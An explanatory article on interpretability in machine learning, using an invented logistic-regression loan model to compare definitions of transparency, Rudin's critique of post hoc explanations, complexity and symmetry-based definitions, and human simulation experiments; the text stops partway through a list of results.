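# What interpretability means in machine learning, and whether models can give reasons for their outputs

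## What a classifier learns and why people ask for more than accuracy

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a model works or why it produced a particular output. Interest in it grew as models moved into lending, medicine and the courts, where an unexplained output can lead to someone being refused a loan or jailed. As Zachary Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the word has no settled technical definition, and people who ask for an interpretable model often want different things. Most of the debate has been about supervised classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples to predict the label of a new input.

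### How a classifier learns

Supervised learning uses a set of examples, each pairing an input with a label. The input is described by its features, which are measured properties such as a person's income or the colour of a pixel. The label is the recorded answer for that input. For a lender, the inputs are past borrowers, and each label records whether the borrower repaid. The model is a mathematical function that takes an input's features and returns an estimate of its label. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters.

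At first the estimates are poor. A loss function measures the gap between each estimate and the true label, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss on the examples. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives cross-entropy as a common loss for classification. With two possible labels, the cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. Suppose a model gives a borrower a 33% chance of repaying. If the borrower defaults, the loss is about 0.4. If the borrower repays, the loss is about 1.1, and training will adjust the parameters to slightly raise the estimate for such a borrower. In its basic form, the procedure includes no other instruction about what the model should learn.

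The rule a classifier learns can be very simple. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) give the example of predicting the sex of an abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best rule based on that feature alone is to guess male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. It beats random guessing but is still often wrong, and anyone can find it without knowing biology by counting the males and females with each number of rings.

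A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough parameters can fit the noise in them as well as the pattern, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore hold some examples back as a test set. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) split the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features each, into 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. According to Hardt and Recht, a good test score means that the model performs well on fresh data from the same process that generated the training data.

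Someone also has to add a decision rule that turns the model's prediction into an action. For example, a spam filter discards every message whose predicted probability of being spam exceeds some threshold.

### A loan model and a refused applicant

Take an invented lender whose model uses three features: the applicant's income, their debt ratio (here, the share of their available credit that they have already used) and the number of payments they have made late. Training has produced this formula:

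log-odds of repayment = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.05 × debt ratio in per cent − 0.8 × late payments

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure, so a probability of exactly one half has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. To get from log-odds z back to a probability, one computes 1 / (1 + e^−z), the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A model of this form goes by the name of logistic regression. The lender's decision rule is to approve the loan if the probability of repayment is at least 0.5. (A real lender would probably set the bar higher, since a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns. The rule is a separate choice from the model.)

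Now someone applies with an income of 40 thousand, a debt ratio of 30% and one late payment. The three terms are 1.6, −1.5 and −0.8, which add up to −0.7. That corresponds to a probability of about 33%, and the lender refuses the loan.

Each weight in the formula has a fairly plain meaning. As Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* shows, raising a feature by one unit, with the others unchanged, multiplies the odds by e to the power of its weight. One more late payment multiplies the odds of repayment by about 0.45, cutting them by more than half. An extra thousand of income raises them by about 4%. Anyone with a pocket calculator can check every step of the refusal. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression in its credit models.

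### What changes with a neural network

The same kind of training works for a neural network, which computes a far more complicated function. Instead of the loan model's single weighted sum, a network computes many, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and passes the results to another layer, which does the same. Problems with many input variables, such as recognising objects in images, tend to need models with many millions of parameters.

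In the loan model, the weight of −0.8 means that a late payment lowers the score by 0.8. In a large network trained on the same borrowers, a typical weight would connect two intermediate quantities that nobody chose or named. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between.

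Researchers can work out some of what happens inside a neural network. Barez and colleagues recount early studies that examined the individual units, or neurons, of networks trained on text and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In image networks, other researchers found early layers that detected edges and deeper ones that responded to more complex patterns. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so inspecting neurons one by one will not produce anything as easy to interpret as the loan model's three weights.

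### Why a good test score does not satisfy everyone

Anyone can measure the accuracy of a black box by running it on a test set. In an early blog post on KDnuggets, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), Lipton concluded that people who ask for interpretability must therefore want something other than accuracy.

According to Caruana and colleagues, a large American project in the mid-1990s tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC measures how reliably a model ranks the patients who died above those who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet the project's members decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression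 instead.

A third kind of model, a set of readable rules, produced the result that alarmed them. One rule assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The data did contain this pattern, because asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule would therefore have scored well on a test set from the same records. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld from asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

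The researchers knew several ways of repairing the networks for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted, for instance among pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that a doctor could notice and set to zero or make positive. Readable models were not always less accurate. Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a newer kind of model, which adds up one visible curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It scored 0.857 on the second of the project's datasets, slightly ahead of the 0.846 scored by a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), which is much less readable. The asthma term was again visible and could be deleted.

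This case fits Lipton's general argument that people demand interpretability when the formal objective of supervised learning, performance on a test set, differs from the real costs of using the model. The usual scores are calculated from only the predictions and the true labels, so if people who already have those scores still ask for an interpretation, they must care about something the scores leave out. Often nobody knows how to write it as a formula. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to pick productive people while staying within the law and treating applicants decently, and only the first of these looks much like a quantity to optimise. In the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton points out that if developers could express such aims as simple functions, they might just add them to the training objective and consider the problem solved.

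Lending has its own mismatch between the training examples and the people a model must score. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so its examples all come from people whom some earlier rule accepted, but the model has to score everyone who applies. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that a test on past accepted loans will overstate how well the model works, since those applicants looked safest. The lender will never have a label for the refused applicant with the score of −0.7, who may have been among the third who would have repaid.

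Interpretation is not necessarily the remedy for every such gap. Kozodoi and colleagues had an unusual set of loans that a lender had approved at random, which let them check their methods against the true population of applicants. They found that a better way of estimating a model's performance, used to decide how many applicants to accept, could raise profit by about 8%. Lenders can apply this method without understanding the model's weights. Lipton also expects richer loss functions to close part of the gap. His diagnosis explains why people look for something beyond accuracy, but it doesn't show that interpretation will provide it.

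### Five things people hope to get

Lipton sorts the hopes that researchers attach to interpretability into five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

Trust is the most common reason people give for wanting interpretability, and the hardest to define. If trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. But a police force might trust a model to forecast recorded crime accurately and still not trust it to account for racial bias in the records, or for the effect of sending more officers to the same streets. Trust can also depend on which cases a model gets wrong. A person loses little by handing control to a model that fails only where people also fail, but has more reason to supervise one that makes mistakes no person would make.

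The second aim, causality, matters mainly to scientists. A regression model might show a strong association between birth defects and thalidomide, a drug once given to pregnant women, and so give researchers a hypothesis to test. The model cannot show that the drug causes the defects, because an unmeasured factor might explain the association.

Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions differ from those it was trained under, a difference known as distribution shift. The asthma rule is Lipton's example of a model that would fail in this way, since acting on its predictions would change the treatment that made them accurate. People can also cause the shift on purpose. Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before. If the refused applicant doubled their limit, with the same debt and income, their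 debt ratio would fall from 30% to 15%, their score would rise from −0.7 to 0.05, and the lender would approve the loan at a probability of about 51%. A lender that can read its own formula can at least anticipate that borrowers might do this.

A model may be used to help a person make a decision, and an answer alone is often little help. Lipton calls this concern informativeness. He compares the person to a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper and gets only the name of a conference. A diagnosis model that also showed similar past cases would be more useful to a doctor, even if the doctor learned nothing about how the model works internally.

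The last reason people ask for more than accuracy is fairness. Courts already use predictions of reoffending when deciding whom to release, and high accuracy or AUC offers little assurance that those predictions do not discriminate by race.

These aims can conflict, and a method that serves one may not help with another. Some also matter more than others in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project. Twenty named understanding patterns in data, 20 named trust, and 18 named debugging, which Lipton does not list separately. Only three named complying with regulations. The sample is small and probably leans towards people who like these tools. The respondents also build and study models, which may be why so few mentioned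 regulations.

### Understanding a model and being given a reason

The refused applicant is in a different position from these people. In Lipton's account, someone turned down for a loan might want to know the reasoning so they can make a stronger application next time, or contest a mistaken premise and get the decision overturned. The mismatch diagnosis only loosely explains this demand, because the applicant could still ask why even if the lender's training objective captured everything the lender cared about.

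Discussions of interpretability often conflate two questions. The first is what would make a model understandable, whether that means grasping the whole model, its parts or how it was trained. The second is whether a model can give a reason for its output, as a loan officer can give a reason and then has to defend it. Suppose a lender prints its model's formula on a refusal letter. The applicant can now follow every step, which mostly settles the first question but leaves the second open. The formula records that late payments were associated with default among earlier borrowers, and it is not obvious that this is a reason to refuse this particular applicant. Lipton doubts that it is, because such a model has learned only which inputs go with which labels.

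Language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, now write explanations of their answers in ordinary sentences. Moshkovitz and colleagues class a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, as an after-the-fact explanation. These explanations are fluent, but they may or may not describe what actually produced the answer.

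## The meanings given to interpretability

A model can meet one definition of interpretability and fail another. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* sorts the definitions into two groups, transparency and post hoc explanation. A model is transparent if a person can understand how it works. A post hoc explanation accounts for an output after the model has produced it, without changing the model, and may leave it unclear how the model works. The boundary between the groups is not sharp, since some post hoc methods are used to investigate what a network's parameters do.

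### Three kinds of transparency

The most demanding kind of transparency is simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its input and parameters in reasonable time. The loan model is easy to simulate because it takes only three multiplications and a sum. A decision tree sends each case through a chain of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. A person can follow one applicant through twenty questions in a minute, but a full tree of that depth has about a million end points, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction.

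Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A decision tree node that tests whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150 meets this requirement. A linear formula doesn't meet it if the inputs are anonymous scores from a data broker, even if the arithmetic is simple.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data, which is reassuring if a lender retrains its model automatically. Deep networks have no such guarantee.

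Post hoc explanations include a written account of a decision, a picture of what part of a network responds to, and a list of similar past cases. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in an output. Lipton says one clear advantage of such methods is that developers can apply them to an opaque model without losing accuracy.

### A readable weight can mislead

Linear models seem more interpretable than they are when judged by decomposability. In Lipton's example, a model predicts flu from vaccination, and the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

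An invented example shows how this happens. In a population of 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people, vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. If 800 of the old people and 200 of the young are vaccinated, then 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu (80 old and 4 young), but only 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated (40 old and 32 young). A logistic regression with vaccination as its only feature will give it a weight of about +0.17, as if the vaccine caused flu. If age is added as a second feature, the weight on vaccination becomes about −0.8.

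Both weights correctly describe an association in the data, but only with the model's other features held fixed, so it is a mistake to read either weight without knowing what those features are. The loan model's −0.8 for a late payment applies when comparing people with equal incomes and debt ratios, and it would probably change if the lender removed the debt ratio from the model.

Correlated features cause a related problem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that with such features very different linear models can perform equally well, so a small change in the data may produce a new set of weights. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, advise against interpreting weights that change in this way.

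### Definitions that depend on a person

Other definitions start from the person who is supposed to understand the system. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or present it, "in understandable terms to a human", and propose experiments to determine which systems have it. They distinguish global interpretability, which means knowing the general patterns in a model, from local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for one decision. A regulator looking for discrimination would need global interpretability, while the refused applicant needs only the local kind.

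Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition borrowed from Biran and Cotton. This is stricter than requiring only a presentation in understandable terms. A clear but false story about a refusal arguably meets that looser requirement, but someone who believes it does not understand what caused the refusal. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it.

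Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract knowledge about relationships in the data, where that knowledge is relevant to a particular audience. They are more interested in the subject being modeled than in the model. A doctor who learned from the pneumonia rules that intensive care had been protecting asthmatics would have gained this kind of knowledge.

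If interpretability depends on the observer, the same model can be interpretable to a statistician but not to a borrower. Leblanc (2023) accepts this in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, and calls the person who assesses a model its judge. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, defines interpretability as how far an observer can gain a meaningful understanding from something, whether a model, an event or an account. It offers this as a working definition and gives no scale for measuring it.

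### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin reserves the word "interpretable" for models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Designers achieve this by constraining the model's form, for example by allowing only a few rules or requiring predicted risk to rise with age. The useful constraints vary by field, so Rudin thinks there can be no single definition of interpretability. The alternative is to train a black box and then build a second model that imitates it and serves as its explanation. Rudin counts a formula as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if it is kept secret, even if it is simple.

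Rudin argues that nobody should use a black box explained by a second model for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model can do the job. If the second model always matched the black box, it could replace the black box, so an explanation that is simpler than its black box must be wrong somewhere. If the two agree in 90% of cases, for example, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives one may be unable to tell whether theirs is wrong.

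An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different information. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear imitation could rely on race even if COMPAS never uses it.

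Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Such a map doesn't show how the network uses the highlighted pixels.

Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see how the score is calculated will struggle to decide how much to adjust for this, or may not realise they need to. The score also requires more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of these items, more than half of all forms will contain an error. Using another model to explain the score means there are two models to debug.

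Leblanc agrees that explanations of black boxes are unreliable but thinks that interpretable models need explanation methods too. A readable formula does not show which training examples influenced it most, or what a particular applicant would have to change to get a different decision.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to second models that stand in for the first, but not to every true statement about an output. For instance, if the refused applicant had made no late payment, their score would have been 0.1 and the lender would have approved the loan. That statement is exactly true, although it leaves out most of the formula. Rudin also uses true but incomplete explanations in an appendix, which describes a model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusing a loan. The lender needs to show an applicant only one ground that applied, because any one is enough for a refusal.

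The statement about the late payment is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. Rudin's objection to these is different. She argues that several changes would usually work, and the lender does not know which would be easiest for the applicant. If the model is a black box, the other objections still apply.

### Claims about the inside of a network

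Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define it in *Unboxing the Black Box* as "studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Its practitioners also use the word "feature", but they mean something the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. They look for circuits, groups of neurons and connections that together perform a task, such as combining detected curves into a more complex shape.

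A feature attribution might show that some pixels contributed heavily to an output, while a mechanistic account has to describe the steps between those pixels and the output. Researchers can test a mechanistic account by altering a component and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic work as post hoc because it starts from a trained network, but its goal is closer to decomposability. So far, most studies have explained only fragments of a network.

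Researchers also use the word "explainability" in different ways. Miller treats it as a synonym of interpretability, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use it to mean understanding why a system gave an output and use "interpretability" to mean understanding how the system works inside. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability is the ability to connect that structure to existing scientific knowledge. For example, astrophysicists describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with short formulas fitted to simulations. The formulas are interpretable because astrophysicists understand how each parameter changes the density curve, but they are not explainable because astrophysicists cannot say why the curve has that shape.

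By this standard the loan model is already interpretable. To make it explainable, someone would have to link the −0.8 to what economists know about why people default. Gambhir and colleagues believe that a model generally can't be explainable without being interpretable, because a scientist has to identify some behaviour of the model before connecting it to anything. An explainable model in their sense meets a higher standard than an interpretable one, whereas Rudin uses the terms so that an explained model is inferior to an interpretable one.

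### Defining interpretability by the cost of answering questions

Most of these definitions cannot be used to decide whether one model is more interpretable than another. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed one that can, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. For a given question about a model's output on some input, they consider how the worst-case computing time needed to answer it grows with the size of the model. One class of models is strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to that question, if answering it for the first class belongs to an easier category of computational problem.

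They studied three questions. How few features would have to change to reverse the output? What is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever the others are? If some features are fixed, how many possible inputs give a positive output?

For the refused applicant, the answer to the first question is one, because removing the late payment would be enough. The answer to the second is all three features. A high enough income, a low enough debt ratio or a clean payment record would each have reversed the decision with the other two features unchanged, so fixing only two features does not guarantee a refusal.

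Barceló and colleagues proved their results for models with yes-or-no features:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the output | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees the output | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Number of inputs with a positive output | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

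A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method for the hard problems is fast in every case. To answer the first question for a linear model, a computer can rank the features by how strongly each supports the current output and reverse the top few. In a network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the others, so the computer may have to search through combinations of features.

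The results largely support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. The table shows linear models and networks tied on counting, but a computer can approximate the answer efficiently for linear models but not for networks. Neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable than the other in general. Using a finer measure of difficulty and some further assumptions, the same researchers also showed that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36.

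The definition measures how hard a question is for a computer to answer and leaves out people. It also ranks whole classes of models by their worst cases. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs belongs to a hard class, but a computer can immediately check all 1,024 combinations of those inputs. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they point out that the ranking depends on which questions one picks.

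### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that existing definitions give no formal test for interpretability and no guidance for designing interpretable models. They define a symmetry as a transformation that preserves some structure, and call a model interpretable for a given user if it satisfies the four symmetries they propose.

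Inference equivariance means that the user can predict the model's outputs. Formally, the user can get an answer in their own terms either by running the model and translating its output, or by translating the input and predicting the answer with their mental model. The two answers must always match. Checking this for every possible input is infeasible unless the inputs are tiny, since even at 10 by 10 pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images.

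Information invariance makes the check manageable. It requires that the input can be compressed into something much smaller without losing anything relevant to the output. To tell cats from dogs, for instance, a model does not need the brightness of each pixel.

Concept-closure invariance requires the translation to preserve meaning. For example, "black" can be translated into French as "noir", which refers to the same objects, but not as "un". For this reason, Barbiero and colleagues do not consider a decision tree interpretable if it tests single pixels.

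The last condition, structural invariance, requires the model to have a form the user can reason about. The paper's example is a model that gives a high probability if exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can think only in weighted sums has no mental model that matches it, but a researcher who can also reason about nonlinear functions of those sums has one. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

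This definition makes precise the idea that interpretability depends on the user, which most other definitions only mention. It also has disputable consequences. For example, it rules out ordinary feature attribution as a route to interpretability, because attributions work on the original inputs and do not guarantee a smaller set of variables that contains everything relevant.

But the framework takes the user's possible mental models as given, and most of the practical problem is finding out what they are. A lender, for example, has no list of the functions that its applicants can reason with. The claim that the four symmetries are enough is a hypothesis, and Barbiero and colleagues allow that future work may add more. They reject the view that no universal mathematical definition is possible, because theirs includes the user as a variable. This answers the objection that users differ,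 but it does not show that people would find the models that meet the definition understandable.

### Five cases

The table applies these notions to the loan model and four other cases.

| Notion | Loan model | Linear model with a million features | Very deep decision tree | Small neural network | Human decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes | No | For one case, perhaps | Yes, if small enough | No |
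| Decomposability | Yes | Only if every feature is meaningful | Yes, if every question is meaningful | Usually not | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Post hoc explanation | Available | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| Observer understands the cause of a decision | Yes | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Uncertain |
| Form constrained to be useful to people | Yes | Not unless most weights are zero | Not as a whole | Not unless designed for it | Does not apply |
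| Fast answers to the three questions (for the class) | Two of three | Two of three | Two of three | None | Undefined |
| Four symmetries | For users who can reason with weighted sums | For almost nobody | Not as a whole | For a few users | Nobody can check |

The definitions differ most over the linear model with a million features. It is trained with the same mathematics as the loan model, and a computer can sort its weights in moments. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need almost four months without sleep to calculate a single output. The model therefore tends to count as interpretable under definitions based on mathematics but not under those based on human capacities.

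Whether the deep tree counts as interpretable depends on if someone wants to understand one decision or the whole model. An applicant can follow the path that led to their refusal, but an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats everyone cannot read it all. Its training is only partly transparent because, as Rudin notes, the usual methods choose one question at a time without looking for the best overall tree, and a small change in the data can produce a completely different one.

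A model can be simulatable without being decomposable. Someone with a calculator could reproduce the small network's output exactly in an hour and still not know what the intermediate numbers stand for. Lipton concludes that a compact network can be more transparent than a high-dimensional linear model or a deep tree, and that none of these types is inherently interpretable. He adds that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match a network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable, while networks can work from raw inputs that people recognise.

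People have none of the three kinds of transparency, since nobody can trace a loan officer's decision through the brain. Lipton argues that if people are interpretable at all, it is because they can explain their decisions afterwards. An observer then understands the cause of a decision only if the explanation is correct. Anyone who rejects a model for being opaque but accepts a loan officer's judgement therefore needs a reason other than transparency, such as that the officer can be questioned and held responsible.

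### Whether transparency costs accuracy

Rudin rejects the common assumption that the most accurate models are the least transparent, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records. Her main example is a three-rule model produced by CORELS, an algorithm she helped develop. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

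Rudin's second example is a credit-scoring competition that FICO ran in 2018. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better on the data.

Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set argument. A finite dataset usually doesn't determine one best model, so many different models will come close to the best accuracy. If that set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. This isn't guaranteed, and finding such a model can be computationally hard. Rudin adds that understanding a model helps people fix the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved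 it significantly.

Murdoch and colleagues argue, by contrast, that practitioners often face a trade-off, because constraining a model leaves fewer functions to choose from. Gambhir and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions that a model can represent. Such trade-offs are compatible with Rudin's claim, because a wider choice of functions can never worsen the best fit to the training examples, but it improves predictions on new cases only if the extra functions are needed to capture the true pattern and the data are good enough to identify them. The size of the trade-off therefore has to be measured for each problem.

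The measured gap in predictive performance between simple and complex models varies a lot. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on seven tabular datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On three of them, logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974. A single decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on that dataset, so most of the gap was specific to linear models rather than common to readable ones.

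Rudin could fairly reply that her claim is about data after careful preprocessing, and that better features might have improved logistic regression's results. But Lipton points out that engineered features can be hard to understand. Some models also fall between a linear model and a black box. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and include linear models as a special case. The pneumonia model that slightly outperformed a random forest belongs to this family. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that boosted additive models were among the two strongest at predicting numerical quantities.

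Some recent models are almost as accurate as black boxes, but they are interpretable in a looser sense. The network that *XNNTab* introduces scored within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a model that predicts by weighting the labels of known examples, so a user can see how much each example counted. Across 55 datasets, it was not significantly less accurate than leading black-box models for tabular data. However, a neural network calculates the weights by placing each case in a space of 512 dimensions. A user can see which past borrowers influenced a loan refusal, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant.

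Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images. She points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical head or wing. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. Their predictions are actually based on the comparisons, although the measure of similarity is itself learned.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods which explicitly search for small models take significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra time is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where using a flawed model is worse than spending more of an analyst's time.

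## How interpretability is measured

Developers often call a model interpretable because it belongs to a family considered interpretable, such as short rule lists or linear models with few features. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that this standard amounts to "you'll know it when you see it" and gives no way to compare models. They sorted tests of such claims into three levels.

### Three levels of evaluation

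In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. A lender could show some loan officers the loan model's recommendations and its formula, and show others only the recommendations. It could then plant typing errors in some applications and count how many each group catches. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing the result with how much an explanation written by a person helps. Tests like this measure what the lender cares about, but they are slow and take up experts' time.

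A human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Researchers could show members of the public the loan formula and ask what the model would decide about invented applicants. These participants cost less than loan officers, and the researchers can control conditions such as the time allowed.

A functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants. The researcher measures a property of the model as a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of features in the loan model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They also ask researchers to match their claims to the kind of test they ran, so a count of features would not support a claim that the formula helps loan officers.

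### Simulation tests

Many experiments with people use simulation tests. In a forward-simulation test, participants see an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose a participant sees the loan formula and an applicant with an income of 60 thousand, a debt ratio of 20% and two late payments. The right prediction is a refusal, because 2.4, −1.0 and −1.6 add up to −0.2.

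In a counterfactual-simulation test, participants see an input and its output, and predict what the output would be if the input changed. For example, they might be asked whether the refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of 50 thousand instead of 40. The applicant would still have been refused, because the score would only have risen from −0.7 to −0.3. In the version Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed, participants instead have to find a change that produces a given output.

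The result is the percentage of correct predictions, which means little without a baseline. If a lender approves 70% of applicants, someone who knows nothing about its model can score 70% by always answering "approve", so a group that scores 72% with the formula in front of them has gained almost nothing from it. An explanation succeeds if people score clearly higher with it than without it.

Participants can also do well by knowing the subject. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict the output of a neural network that judged whether film reviews were positive and was right about 81% of the time. A participant who ignored the network and judged every review correctly would have matched it about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose reviews so that the network's right and wrong answers were equally common, so this strategy would score only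 50%. They also tested people on inputs other than those explained to them, because some explanations give away the output.

### Experiments with house prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the model had either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so differences between the first four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

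Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because its errors were smaller on average than theirs.

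The researchers also tested whether people would correct a serious mistake. Both formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same result.

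In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 participants, but only among those who weren't warned about the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that people overlooked this combination because the formula overloaded them with information.

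The participants were lay people who saw a few dozen apartments at most, and a loan officer who used the same formula every day might do better. Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartment by reading the formula and working out where it would fail.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Hase and Bansal tested post hoc explanations on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students made 2,166 predictions about the film-review network and a second network, which used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's behaviour and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again.

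Across both kinds of test, students averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the personal records before they saw any explanations. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation, and only two produced a clear improvement:

- LIME, which imitates a model near one input with a simple linear formula, raised accuracy on the personal records by 11 percentage points, give or take 9.
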